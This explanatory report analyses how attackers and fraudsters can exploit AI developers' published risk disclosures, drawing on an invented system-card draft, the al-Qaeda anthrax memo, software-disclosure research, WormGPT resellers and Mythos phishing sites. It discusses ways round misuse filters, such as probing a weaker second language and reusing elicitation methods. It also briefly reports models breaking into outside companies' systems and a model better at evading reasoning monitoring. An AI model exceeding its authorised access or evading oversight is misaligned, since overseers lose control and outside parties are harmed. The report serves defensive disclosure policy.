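# How malicious actors can misuse AI developers' published risk disclosures, and how to write disclosures that limit it

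## What AI developers publish about risk, and how it can be misused

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about the harm their models could do. These report how well a model performed on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, what the company has done to prevent misuse, and how much danger it thinks remains. Researchers, customers, journalists and governments read them to judge the company's safety claims. They are also available to people who want to commit fraud or break into a network, and to people looking for an alarming or reassuring sentence to quote from a well-known company. These documents are hard to write because the details outsiders need to check a claim are often the details an attacker would want.

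### The documents and their readers

The most common risk disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models. It has chapters on their training, OpenAI's internal use of them, their safeguards, and their abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI systems. Cards also change after publication. The GPT-6.2 card has a change log, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and updates next to the new cards. Anthropic (2026) condenses its own cards into summary tables for people who will not read a whole one.

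A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the overall risk across its models, covering both the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards against it. Anthropic published the first under its current safety policy in February 2026, to assess how far its systems pose catastrophic risk given their abilities and the measures in place. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), these reports appear every three to six months, and the August edition ran to 186 pages. Few people will read a report that long, so most will see only extracts that someone else chose. A developer may also revise its judgements later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate its models, and in August changed its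 rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

In a safeguard report, a developer argues that a particular set of protections is good enough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assesses whether the company had met its own standard for models that might help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, slower checks afterwards, vetting of customers exempt from the filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, hired firms that watch forums and black markets, and plans for quick repair. Anthropic removed some text from the public version, including "information that could enable threat actors".

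Threat reports describe how people misused a developer's models and how the developer responded, usually by closing accounts. They come from the teams that look for abuse, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish them. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025, for example, described a criminal who had used the company's coding tool to extort money from at least 17 organisations.

Incident reports deal with the developer's own failures. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. In a letter of 10 August, a group of members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the members asked which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and what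 task prompts the testers had given the models. These are reasonable questions for an overseer, but they are also among the first that someone trying to make a model do the same again would ask.

Developers publish this information partly because some laws now require it, and partly for reasons that researchers gave before any such law existed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) was led by Google DeepMind, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. It recommended reporting so that other developers could avoid training dangerous systems, outsiders could criticise a risk assessment before release, scientists could study the problem, and policymakers could see it for themselves.

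Most readers see only what the company publishes, but METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, read a version of one part of Anthropic's February report that included five passages missing from the public text, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rest largely on self-reporting. This reliance on self-reporting is the best argument for publishing detail, because outsiders have little besides the company's own reasoning to judge its conclusions by.

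### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. For example, testers might count how many practice computer networks a model can break into. The company then compares the results with thresholds it set earlier. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same paragraph also describes the stronger protections OpenAI had added.

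Those protections, called safeguards, stop or detect misuse. They include a model's trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. A developer can sell the same ability with different safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, one for general use with extra protections in biology and cybersecurity, and the other with a different level of safeguards.

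Testers usually have to remove a model's safeguards to measure its ability, because a model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of what it knows. The set-ups behind these "safeguards-off" results vary, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes two. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, which acts on a computer by itself, it left out the additional safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. For a simulated covert influence campaign, the company went further and tested a "helpful-only" variant, which had received less safety training. Customers use neither set-up, so someone who accurately quotes the refusal result but leaves out the set-up gives a false picture of the product.

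Elicitation means using tools, prompting or extra training to get a model's best performance in a test. It matters because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its results considerably. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, cite a simpler case, in which researchers got better answers by putting "Take a deep breath" before the task. Testers can never be completely sure that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt might reveal it. Careful developers therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation, and then have to decide how much of their method to publish.

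Even a high score does not show that a model makes anyone more dangerous. Showing that requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other means they have. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, along with instructions. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but it did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that did measure uplift had more mixed results.

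Developers now try to estimate uplift in their own tests, with varying success. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a result from Anthropic's November 2026 card. Graders estimated that the work teams had done with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The estimate did not come from a comparison with a group that worked without the model, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

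Much therefore depends on how the test was built. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports a November 2026 post in which Anthropic admitted that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals [evaluations] someone built". The qualification is honest, but it is easily lost when someone repeats only the headline result.

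### An invented draft

A made-up example makes the problem easier to handle. Suppose that a developer is about to publish a system card and that someone has the job of reviewing the draft. The developer, the model and all of the figures are invented. The reviewer has marked five passages:

- Passage A: "With safeguards off, the model completed 12 of 40 network-attack exercises. Its predecessor completed 5."
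- Passage B: an account of the elicitation, that is, of the tools and prompting with which the testers raised the model's score from 6 to 12.
- Passage C: "The misuse filter flagged 97% of 900 test requests in English and 81% of 100 in a second language."
- Passage D: "We judge the risk of misuse to be low."
- Passage E: the story of a fraud account that the developer banned, with the signals that exposed it.

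Each passage has a good reason to be in the draft. Passage A lets outsiders follow the trend from one model to the next. Passage B lets them judge whether 12 is a serious attempt at the model's best, though the draft leaves open whether the predecessor got the same help. In Passage C, the filter missed 27 of the English requests and 19 of those in the second language, and people who use the second language have some right to know that the filter does worse in it. Passage D is the conclusion, which readers can only weigh against what comes before. Passage E could help a bank or another AI company recognise the same fraudster.

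Malicious readers could use all five passages. Passage B might save an attacker weeks of experiments. Passage C indicates which language to try, and Passage E gives other fraudsters a list of things to avoid. Passage A, shortened to "completed 12 network-attack exercises", would look good in an advertisement for a criminal hacking service. A reseller could use Passage D to get a nervous customer to stop asking questions.

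### Information hazards and selective use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He specified true information to distinguish these hazards from harm caused by lies or mistakes. He sorted them into many types. Some come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others come from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which a well-resourced team could pursue without being given the details.

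An attention hazard does harm by pointing people to a possibility they had overlooked, even if the facts were already public. Bostrom reasoned that there are countless ways of doing harm and that an adversary has to search among them for a good one. A defender who discusses the most worrying way at length shortens that search. Passage C is the clearest example of the five. Anybody could have tried the second language at any time, and the sentence contains no trick for getting past the filter, but it does give an adversary a reason to try that language first.

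This worry appeared early in the discussion of AI testing. Shevlane and colleagues urged developers to evaluate their models and report what they found, but warned in the same paper that "conducting and reporting" the evaluations carries hazards of its own. They identified four kinds of hazardous material: the results, the test datasets, the elicitation techniques, and any model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous in order to study it. Results could encourage investment in new weapons programmes, and here they repeated a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Techniques could help a bad actor draw the same abilities out of similar models, so they advised most caution with techniques that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find. They also worried that a company might cut corners on safety if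 a competitor's test results showed that it was falling behind.

The reviewer of the invented draft is concerned about what this report calls selective use, which means taking a true statement, figure or method from a disclosure, without its context, for a harmful purpose. It takes two forms. Someone who copies the method in Passage B wants it to work and isn't deceiving anyone. Putting the figure from Passage A in an advertisement deceives a third party, and the deception depends on leaving out the context.

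Selective use is easy to confuse with leaks and disinformation. A leak exposes information the developer meant to keep private. If someone stole Anthropic's unredacted safeguard report, for example, more careful wording in the public version could not have prevented it. Disinformation is false, so the developer can deny it. If the advertiser changes 12 of 40 to 40 of 40, the developer can point to the published page, but if the advertiser quotes the correct figure, the developer has to explain it.

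Honest criticism is hard to tell apart from misuse, because critics also quote passages the developer would rather they did not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the OpenAI card, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and writes "holy hell". He also quotes the parts that reflect well on the company, credits it for reporting plainly, and says where he is unsure. Even a reader who disagrees with all his conclusions can come away with a correct idea of what OpenAI published. Whether a quotation is misuse depends on whether it leaves people with a false belief or the means to do harm, and on what the person quoting wants from that. It does not depend on how harsh the criticism is or how much the quotation harms the company's reputation. A company that counted every unwelcome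 quotation as misuse would have an excuse to publish very little.

### Grades of evidence

Showing that someone has misused a document is much harder than thinking of a way to misuse it. Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, proposed three stages for assessing the misuse of AI systems, and these carry over fairly well to documents. An investigator first asks whether a system could serve a malicious purpose at all (plausibility), then how well it would do so compared with the alternatives (performance), and finally whether anyone uses it that way in practice (observed use).

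The middle stage is difficult for a published disclosure, because nobody has a benchmark for how much a paragraph in a system card helps someone break into networks, and a realistic trial would need real intruders. The best substitute is usually experience with similar publications, most obviously notices of software flaws. The claims in the rest of this subject therefore fall into three grades. A misuse is observed if there is a record of someone using material from an AI developer's disclosure to do harm or to deceive. It has a close analogy if people have done the same with a similar kind of publication, under conditions near enough to expect the same result. Otherwise it is only argued. The warning in Shevlane and colleagues' paper is only argued, because they named nobody who had exploited a published evaluation, and the atomic bomb is too different from a percentage in a system card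 to be a close analogy.

Claims about misuse that have only been argued, without observed cases, may still be true. Goldstein and Sastry point out that observation suffers from a selection effect, since the people one would like to observe are trying not to be seen. An attacker who has learned something from a system card has no reason to cite it. A lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare. The evidence is weaker for copied methods than for misleading advertisements, which have to appear in public to work.

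Predictions can also be wrong about who the misuser will be. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of US government analysts in the 1980s, who feared that if encryption source code became public, the Soviets would use it to break into American networks. That did not happen. Instead, criminals used public encryption to hide from the police. A reviewer of Passage C might reasonably worry first about a foreign intelligence service, but should spend at least as long considering ordinary fraudsters who speak the second language.

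## What attackers can learn from a published risk report

An attacker can learn from a risk disclosure that a harmful use is feasible, which model is good at it or poorly guarded, how the testers raised the model's performance, and where its safeguards are weak. Goldstein and Sastry argue that the likelihood of misuse depends on the attacker's skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. A disclosure can strengthen an attacker's intentions or save them some effort, but it cannot provide money, accomplices or an account that the developer has not banned.

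### That a harmful use is feasible

Readers of Passage A in the invented draft learn that a model without its safeguards completed 12 of 40 network-attack exercises, so such attacks are possible, at least some of the time and against practice targets. They learn something similar about fraud from the fraudster's story in Passage E. Neither passage contains instructions, but both give readers a reason to spend time on an idea they might otherwise have dismissed. Attackers would still have to find a target, a way past the safeguards that customers face, and people who can do whatever the model cannot. Shevlane and colleagues note that attackers can fill gaps in a model's abilities with their own skills, hired workers or other AI systems. But they add that causing harm on a very large scale is hard, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it.

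The best-known example of public worry drawing an enemy's attention to a weapon comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message to Muhammad Atif, head of the group's military committee, listing what he had learned from a book on biological weapons. Despite the extreme danger of these weapons, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only because "the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies kept worrying in public that people could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get.

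The message appears to be genuine. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* summarises a story in *The Wall Street Journal*, which bought a desktop computer from a man who had looted it in Kabul. According to the *Journal*, US officials confirmed that the files were authentic. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces a longer extract, which shows that al-Zawahiri took his details from the book and its references, and that he thought the quickest way forward was to find a specialist. The enemy's warnings interested him in the subject but did not teach him how to do anything.

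Al-Zawahiri did not name the person who had alerted him. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar cited by the Combating Terrorism Center, pointed to William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg also reported that a photograph of Cohen with the bag had turned up in Afghanistan, which the Center treats as an allegation. He argued that the inflated predictions officials made about bioterrorism in those years were wrong and did damage by arousing interest among the people the officials feared.

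Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest was older. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the structure that al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) likewise attributes al-Qaeda's work on these weapons to a longstanding ambition. This evidence doesn't contradict the memo outright, because a group that wanted weapons of mass destruction in general could have overlooked biological ones until its enemies kept talking about them. But the warnings would then have had a smaller effect, steering an existing ambition rather than creating one.

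The interest led to an unsuccessful programme, which al-Zawahiri and Atif started in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their Pakistani microbiologist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, who had a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

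The American WMD Commission, which reviewed the intelligence in 2005, thought the programme had been more serious than this suggests. Its *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* describes an extensive, well-organised effort that had run for two years before September 2001 and was further along than analysts had believed. The commission thought al-Qaeda might have had the equipment for "limited, basic production" of one agent, but was unsure how reliable the underlying reports were. It also judged that the intelligence agencies had been right, before the war, to think al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons.

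One intelligence official told the WMD Commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the size of the work and might still not have understood it without a few papers found in Afghanistan. The memo came to light because a looter sold a computer to a journalist. Records of what attackers learned from others' public statements tend to surface by accident, and some may never surface.

The al-Qaeda case is a close analogy for an attention hazard in a risk report, with two reservations. First, Cohen exaggerated, and the claim that caught al-Zawahiri's attention was that these weapons were easy to make. A developer who accurately reports a mixed result, such as 12 successes in 40 attempts, does not claim this. Second, novelty matters. After OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra, Passage A will not be anyone's first hint that AI can help people break into networks. A passage that describes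 a kind of harm nobody has discussed in public is more dangerous.

Al-Zawahiri's search for a specialist suggests another way attackers could use a modern disclosure. If a developer reports that its model does as well as trained specialists at a dangerous task, someone with the intention and the money but no expert would have an idea of where to look for a substitute. This is an inference, and such a person would still need the materials, which al-Qaeda's microbiologist had trouble obtaining even with a professional's access to laboratories.

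### Which model is able or weakly guarded

Passage A may also help people who have already decided to use AI for an attack and are choosing a model, because it gives the new model's 12 successes next to its predecessor's 5. They could compare several developers' system cards as well, to find the model with the highest hacking score or the lowest refusal rate.

But a system card gives attackers only part of the information they need. To estimate a system's usefulness to a malicious actor, Goldstein and Sastry suggest measuring the quality of its output, its robustness, its cost-effectiveness and its improvement over other methods, including human work. A score from a test with safeguards off leaves out most of this. Customers also can't buy the version of the model in Passage A.

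An attacker who chooses the model with the higher score could end up with the less useful one. The invented developer's new model completed 30% of the exercises with its safeguards off, and the old one completed 12.5%. Suppose that in ordinary use the safeguards stop nine out of ten attack requests to the new model but only half of those to the old one. If each attack were a single request, the new model would succeed about 3% of the time and the old one about 6%. Real attacks take many steps, so these figures are only illustrative.

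To benefit from comparing models' scores, an attacker needs to know how each model behaves with its safeguards on. They also need an account, a way to pay and permission to use the model where they live. A developer can make this harder by vetting customers for its most capable models, banning abusers and applying new safeguards to old models as well. These measures don't help much if a published report names a model that is still poorly guarded, because it reveals a weakness that the scores don't show.

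The claim that criminals use published safety results to choose their models has been argued but not shown. Goldstein and Sastry list ways to find out how people actually misuse AI systems: monitoring by developers, investigations by journalists and open-source researchers, and databases of incidents. Each has weaknesses as evidence of why someone chose a particular model. A developer's threat report covers only people who used that developer's products. The developer's investigators can read what a user asked for but usually cannot see which other products the user considered before opening an account. For example, the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report used its coding tool, but that alone does not explain why he chose it over a competitor's.

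Criminal forums are a better place to look for evidence that criminals use system cards to choose models, because people there have a reason to explain their recommendations. A post that recommended a model and quoted the refusal rate from its system card would count as an observed case. Posts that recommended a model because it was cheap, or because a friend had got away with using it, would suggest that published results matter less. Without such evidence, a reviewer should assume neither that criminals choose models this way nor that they ignore system cards.

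### How the testers raised the score

Passage B explains how the testers raised the model's score from 6 to 12. An attacker can use this more directly than anything in Passage A because it describes a method. It is valuable mainly because it saves labour. Goldstein and Sastry write that elicitation takes much trial and error, and that the most advanced techniques are often confined to the leading AI companies. A detailed account of a successful method could let an outsider skip the failed attempts that came before it.

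The skill an outsider needs depends on the method. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between prompting a model and training it further. Anyone with an account can try a prompt, but further training requires access to the model's inner workings or to a training service, as well as computing power and suitable data. The same paper warns that test questions written to measure a dangerous ability could be used as data to train a model in that ability. A developer that published both its elicitation method and its test set would therefore help attackers more than the separate effects of the two would suggest.

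The safeguards are the main obstacle to using Passage B against the developer's own product. The testers were improving the performance of a model that already complied with their requests, but a customer who uses the same tools and prompts still faces refusals, filters and monitoring. Most of this protection disappears if people can download and modify a model, because they can remove its safeguards before applying the method. A reviewer of Passage B should therefore also consider other companies' models, although a method developed for one model may work poorly on another.

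The nearest equivalent in software security is a public exploit, a program anybody can copy to take advantage of a flaw. *Zero Day Exploit Statistics 2025*, from the security company DeepStrike, gives a recent example, a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail that was patched in April 2026. On 1 May, days after a public exploit appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that attackers used the public exploit. Also, unlike an exploit, which is a finished program, an elicitation method usually needs adapting before it works on another model. The software case therefore makes the risk from Passage B more believable but does not demonstrate it.

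### Where the safeguards are thin

Passages C and E contain the most obvious information about weak points. In Passage C, the misuse filter caught 97% of test requests in English and 81% in a second language. To exploit this gap, readers need a harmful request that the model can fulfil and either the ability to write in that language or a translation tool, but no technical knowledge. Passage E lists the signals that exposed a fraudster, which helps only readers who are planning a similar fraud.

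How much the figures in Passage C help an attacker depends on what the developer does after the filter catches a request. If a blocked request had no consequences and each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have about a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of getting at least one request through in English and about a 65% chance (1 − 0.81⁵) in the second language. If the developer instead closed an account the first time the filter flagged it, and the attacker needed five answers in a row, the chance of success in the second language would fall to 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000. Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that works once will probably work again, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, publishing Passage C is much less risky for a developer that reacts quickly to flagged requests than for one that only blocks them.

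Software researchers have long studied whether publishing a weakness leads to more attacks. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) examined zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers exploit before anyone discloses them publicly. They used lists of known flaws and records from the antivirus company Symantec to identify the malicious files that exploited each flaw. They then searched the download histories of 11 million computers for the earliest appearance of those files. A file that appeared before its flaw became public indicated a zero-day attack.

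The researchers identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in this way. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and in 15 of the 18 cases they hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, attacks became much more common, with between 183 and 85,000 more new malicious files exploiting the flaws each day. The researchers accepted that some of these files might be repackaged copies of the same exploit, but thought it more likely that other criminals were adding proven exploits to their own malware. Among the flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers eventually exploited, 42% were attacked within 30 days of disclosure.

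These results are the best reason to take Passage C seriously, but they have limits. The study covered Windows software on Symantec customers' computers, and it counted malicious files, not victims. The 18 flaws were also unusual because attackers already had working exploits for them. A before-and-after comparison of these flaws cannot establish how many attacks would have followed if they had stayed secret longer.

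It also matters whether a patch is available when a flaw becomes public. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) argued that the choice between full and limited disclosure depends on how both disclosure and patching change the frequency of attacks, so they treated secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and patched flaws as different cases. Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks before and after disclosure, which does not separate the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of publishing its patch.

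Later research suggests the threat is smaller. Allodi and Massacci (2014) found that web attacks were concentrated on around 100 of the 50,000 known flaws in public databases. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that even premature disclosure did not seem to increase the volume of attacks. Most published weaknesses therefore probably attract no attackers. This is compatible with the large increases that Bilge and Dumitras observed, because they looked only at flaws that had already proved useful to criminals.

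Two recent figures from the security industry do not measure the time from disclosure to exploitation, so the 30-day figure from 2008 to 2011 is more informative despite its age. DeepStrike cites a count by Google of 90 zero-day flaws exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Attackers were using these flaws before disclosure, so they cannot have learned about them from a public notice. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites the company VulnCheck, which found that 47.7% of the flaws on its 2025 list of exploited vulnerabilities had identifiers from the same year. VulnCheck presents this as a sign that attackers are getting faster. But a flaw with a 2025 identifier could have come under attack a day after disclosure or eleven months later, and slightly more than half of the flaws on the list were older.

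The software record is a close analogy for Passage C, but the two kinds of weakness can take different amounts of time to fix. Bilge and Dumitras point out that a software flaw remains a threat until everybody has installed the patch, which can take a long time. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can improve the filter for all of its customers at once. If it does so before publishing Passage C, an attacker who reads the card learns about a weakness that no longer exists. A developer that has released its model for download cannot do this, because copies with the old safeguards will stay in circulation, so the software record is a better guide for such models.

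### Attackers who test models themselves

Many people in the industry would reply that capable attackers can open accounts, test the models and find the weak points without reading a system card, so withholding Passage C would only keep the information from honest readers. Evidence from software flaws partly supports this. The groups that exploited the 18 flaws had been doing so for almost a year, on average, before the public heard about them. Disclosure gave those groups no new information and exposed their methods to defenders. According to Bilge and Dumitras, buyers also paid between $5,000 and $500,000 for a flaw, and the price depended partly on how long it stayed secret. Attackers who can afford these prices have little use for publicly known weaknesses.

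AI may be making the reply stronger. Goldstein and Sastry discuss using AI systems to search for weaknesses in other AI systems, which is attractive because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. They have developers in mind, but attackers could use the same approach to test a filter in many languages without hiring anyone who speaks them. If that becomes cheap and easy, Passage C will save them little work.

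Even so, skilled attackers cannot find out everything by testing. They can measure how the public version of a hosted model behaves, but not how well an unreleased model performs or what the hosted model would do with its safeguards off, which they can learn from Passage A. Testing is also risky for them, because every blocked request gives the developer another chance to notice the account. Reading a published page carries no such risk. An attacker who knows from Passage C which language to try can get by with fewer attempts and so leave fewer traces.

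The reply is weakest for people with moderate skills, who can follow up on a hint but would not have done the testing themselves. In the software study, the surge after disclosure probably came from people like this, who reused exploits that others had developed. Similarly, the fraudsters in Passage C who speak the second language could write the requests but might not have thought to test the filter in both languages. Beginners gain less, since they often lack the knowledge to use what the filter lets through.

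The reply also does not address attention hazards. Attackers test a model only after they have become interested in using it, and al-Zawahiri's memo concerned the earlier stage. He had an organisation, though little money for the project, and by his own account the group became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept mentioning them. A reviewer who is told that serious attackers already know everything in a draft should ask whether this includes people who have the means to do harm but have not yet considered using AI to do it.

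## How quotations are used to sell, threaten, lure and reassure

Some malicious actors learn nothing useful from a risk disclosure but quote it to customers or victims, who are more likely to believe a claim with the developer's name on it. People tend to assume that a company would not exaggerate the danger of its own product, so they find an admission like Passage A convincing. A reassurance like Passage D is convincing because the developer has seen evidence that outsiders have not.

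Much AI-related fraud does not depend on a disclosure. Criminals who build a fake download page for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, are using a name that people already know. To tell whether a scheme depends on a disclosure, a reviewer can ask whether it would still work if the developer had never published the document. If it would, better wording in the document will not prevent it, and the developer has to rely on takedown requests and public warnings. Most of the cases below, from 2025 and 2026, use only a familiar name.

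### Advertising criminal tools

A seller on a criminal forum could offer a hacking chatbot "powered by the model that completed 12 network-attack exercises in its maker's own tests". The number is correct, but the seller has left out the 28 failures and the fact that the tests used practice targets and had the model's safeguards turned off. The buyer will not get the model without its safeguards, and the tool may not even contain that model. The buyer is usually another criminal, but the sale can harm other people too, because a tool that falls short of its advertisement may still write convincing fraudulent emails. Security companies and journalists who repeat the advertisement also give defenders an inflated idea of what criminals can do.

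Researchers who examined several of these products found ordinary models inside. WormGPT, the best-known name in the market, first appeared on a criminal forum in June 2023. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, its creator built it on GPT-J, an openly available model, and other sellers took up the name after the original shut down. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, examined two later tools called WormGPT and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral. He told reporters that WormGPT had become "a recognizable brand" for uncensored models.

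Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the sellers of another toolkit, Xanthorox, described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. The sellers probably had a good reason to hide this, since a criminal who knows that his requests go to Google may wonder who is reading them. Sellers who hide the underlying model cannot quote its system card without revealing which company made it.

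People who resell access to well-known models have no such problem, because the model's name is the selling point. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), a service called Poison Claude listed four Anthropic models by name and said it kept prices low by exploiting free credits for new cloud accounts. A seller could easily add a hacking score from the developer's system card to such a list.

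Criminals also exaggerate how much AI their own products contain. Sophos found one seller promoting an update to Cobalt Strike, an established tool for simulating and carrying out intrusions, by stressing that it could now connect to Claude. Sophos thought the connection mainly added convenience. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions a tool advertised as having autonomous AI agents, although Google had seen no evidence of their use in an attack.

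There is therefore direct evidence that criminal sellers use model names and inflated claims about AI. The evidence that they would use figures from a system card is a reasonably close analogy, from another post that Sophos examined. On 10 April 2026, the administrator of a criminal forum described a tool for hiding malware in almost the same words that someone else had posted on X the day before. People who advertise this way could easily copy a sentence from a developer's website.

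Some of their customers would be skeptical, however. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly, some established forum members doubted the claim, though many others speculated about what such AI might do. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) gave buyers another reason for doubt. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of the cases involved only its less restricted models. The report cannot include misuse that Anthropic failed to notice, but it suggests that a seller advertising Mythos is more likely to be offering something else.

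### Threats and hoaxes

An extortionist could quote Passage A in an email to a small company, claiming to have broken into its network with a model whose developer admits it can attack networks. The recipient can confirm that the quotation is real without noticing that the model attacked practice targets with its safeguards off. The main lie is that the sender used the model against the company, or even has access to it.

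Extortion emails sent in a wave in July 2026 worked in much the same way. The senders claimed to have recorded people through their webcams while they watched pornography, and used the name of ShinyHunters, a hacking group that had published stolen customer data. Malwarebytes' *Sextortion scammers are exploiting ShinyHunters data leaks* (2026) found no malware or recording, but the senders had taken email addresses from the leaked data to make the threat more believable. ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam* (2026) lists the rail company Amtrak and the newsletter platform Substack among the sources of the addresses. In a similar case covered by Fox News, the sender demanded $2,000 in cryptocurrency within 48 hours. The one accurate detail in that email concerned a data breach at the cruise company Carnival, which Carnival itself had disclosed.

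These emails are a close analogy for a threat that quotes a risk disclosure, because the senders used a true, checkable fact to support a false claim. But a leaked address suggests that the sender knows something about the recipient, whereas Passage A is the same for everybody. It can persuade a recipient that such an attack is possible, but gives no reason to think that one took place. Some extortionists use no true details at all. BACS's *Web administrator blackmail*, a page of Swiss government guidance, describes scammers who message websites at random, claiming to have hacked the server, and advises people to ignore the messages. No extortion message quoting an AI developer seems to have been published so far.

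A false alarm can spread without anyone demanding money. In 2026 a viral post claimed that Mythos had broken into almost all the classified systems of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, within hours. According to Yellow's *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral*, the original remark, which Senator Mark Warner relayed from General Joshua Rudd, was about an authorised test on the agency's own networks. If that account is right, the people who spread the post left out that the test was authorised. Someone could distort Passage A in a similar way by changing "exercises" to "attacks". The episode is an analogy for a hoax based on a system card, not an observed case, because the remark came from officials rather than a developer's document, and the people who repeated it may have believed it.

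### Fake access to a withheld model

A developer that announces a dangerous ability and then restricts access to the model creates demand for something most people cannot buy. Few of them know what the real application process looks like, so a fake site could quote the figure in Passage A to make them want the model, add that it is "now open to selected partners", and ask for a password, a payment or details of their network. The people most likely to respond are software developers and security staff, who have good reasons to want the model and whose passwords are worth stealing.

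Criminals seem to have followed this pattern after the Mythos announcement. *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026), by the security company BforeAI, reports 3,188 web domains that the company believed were exploiting the Claude and Mythos names between 1 April and 15 May 2026. One site called itself "Mythos by Anthropic" and had a "Request Access" button. Others offered to scan a customer's systems for weaknesses. A company that accepted might hand over its code, its login arrangements and a list of its exposed systems, so attackers could learn about its defences without breaking in.

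BforeAI's total should be treated with caution, partly because the company sells protection against this kind of site. It inferred the purpose of many domains from their names and when they were registered, and acknowledged that some of the security-themed ones could belong to genuine businesses. Around 2,300 of the domains used the name Claude without mentioning Mythos, so they are weak evidence of the announcement's effect.

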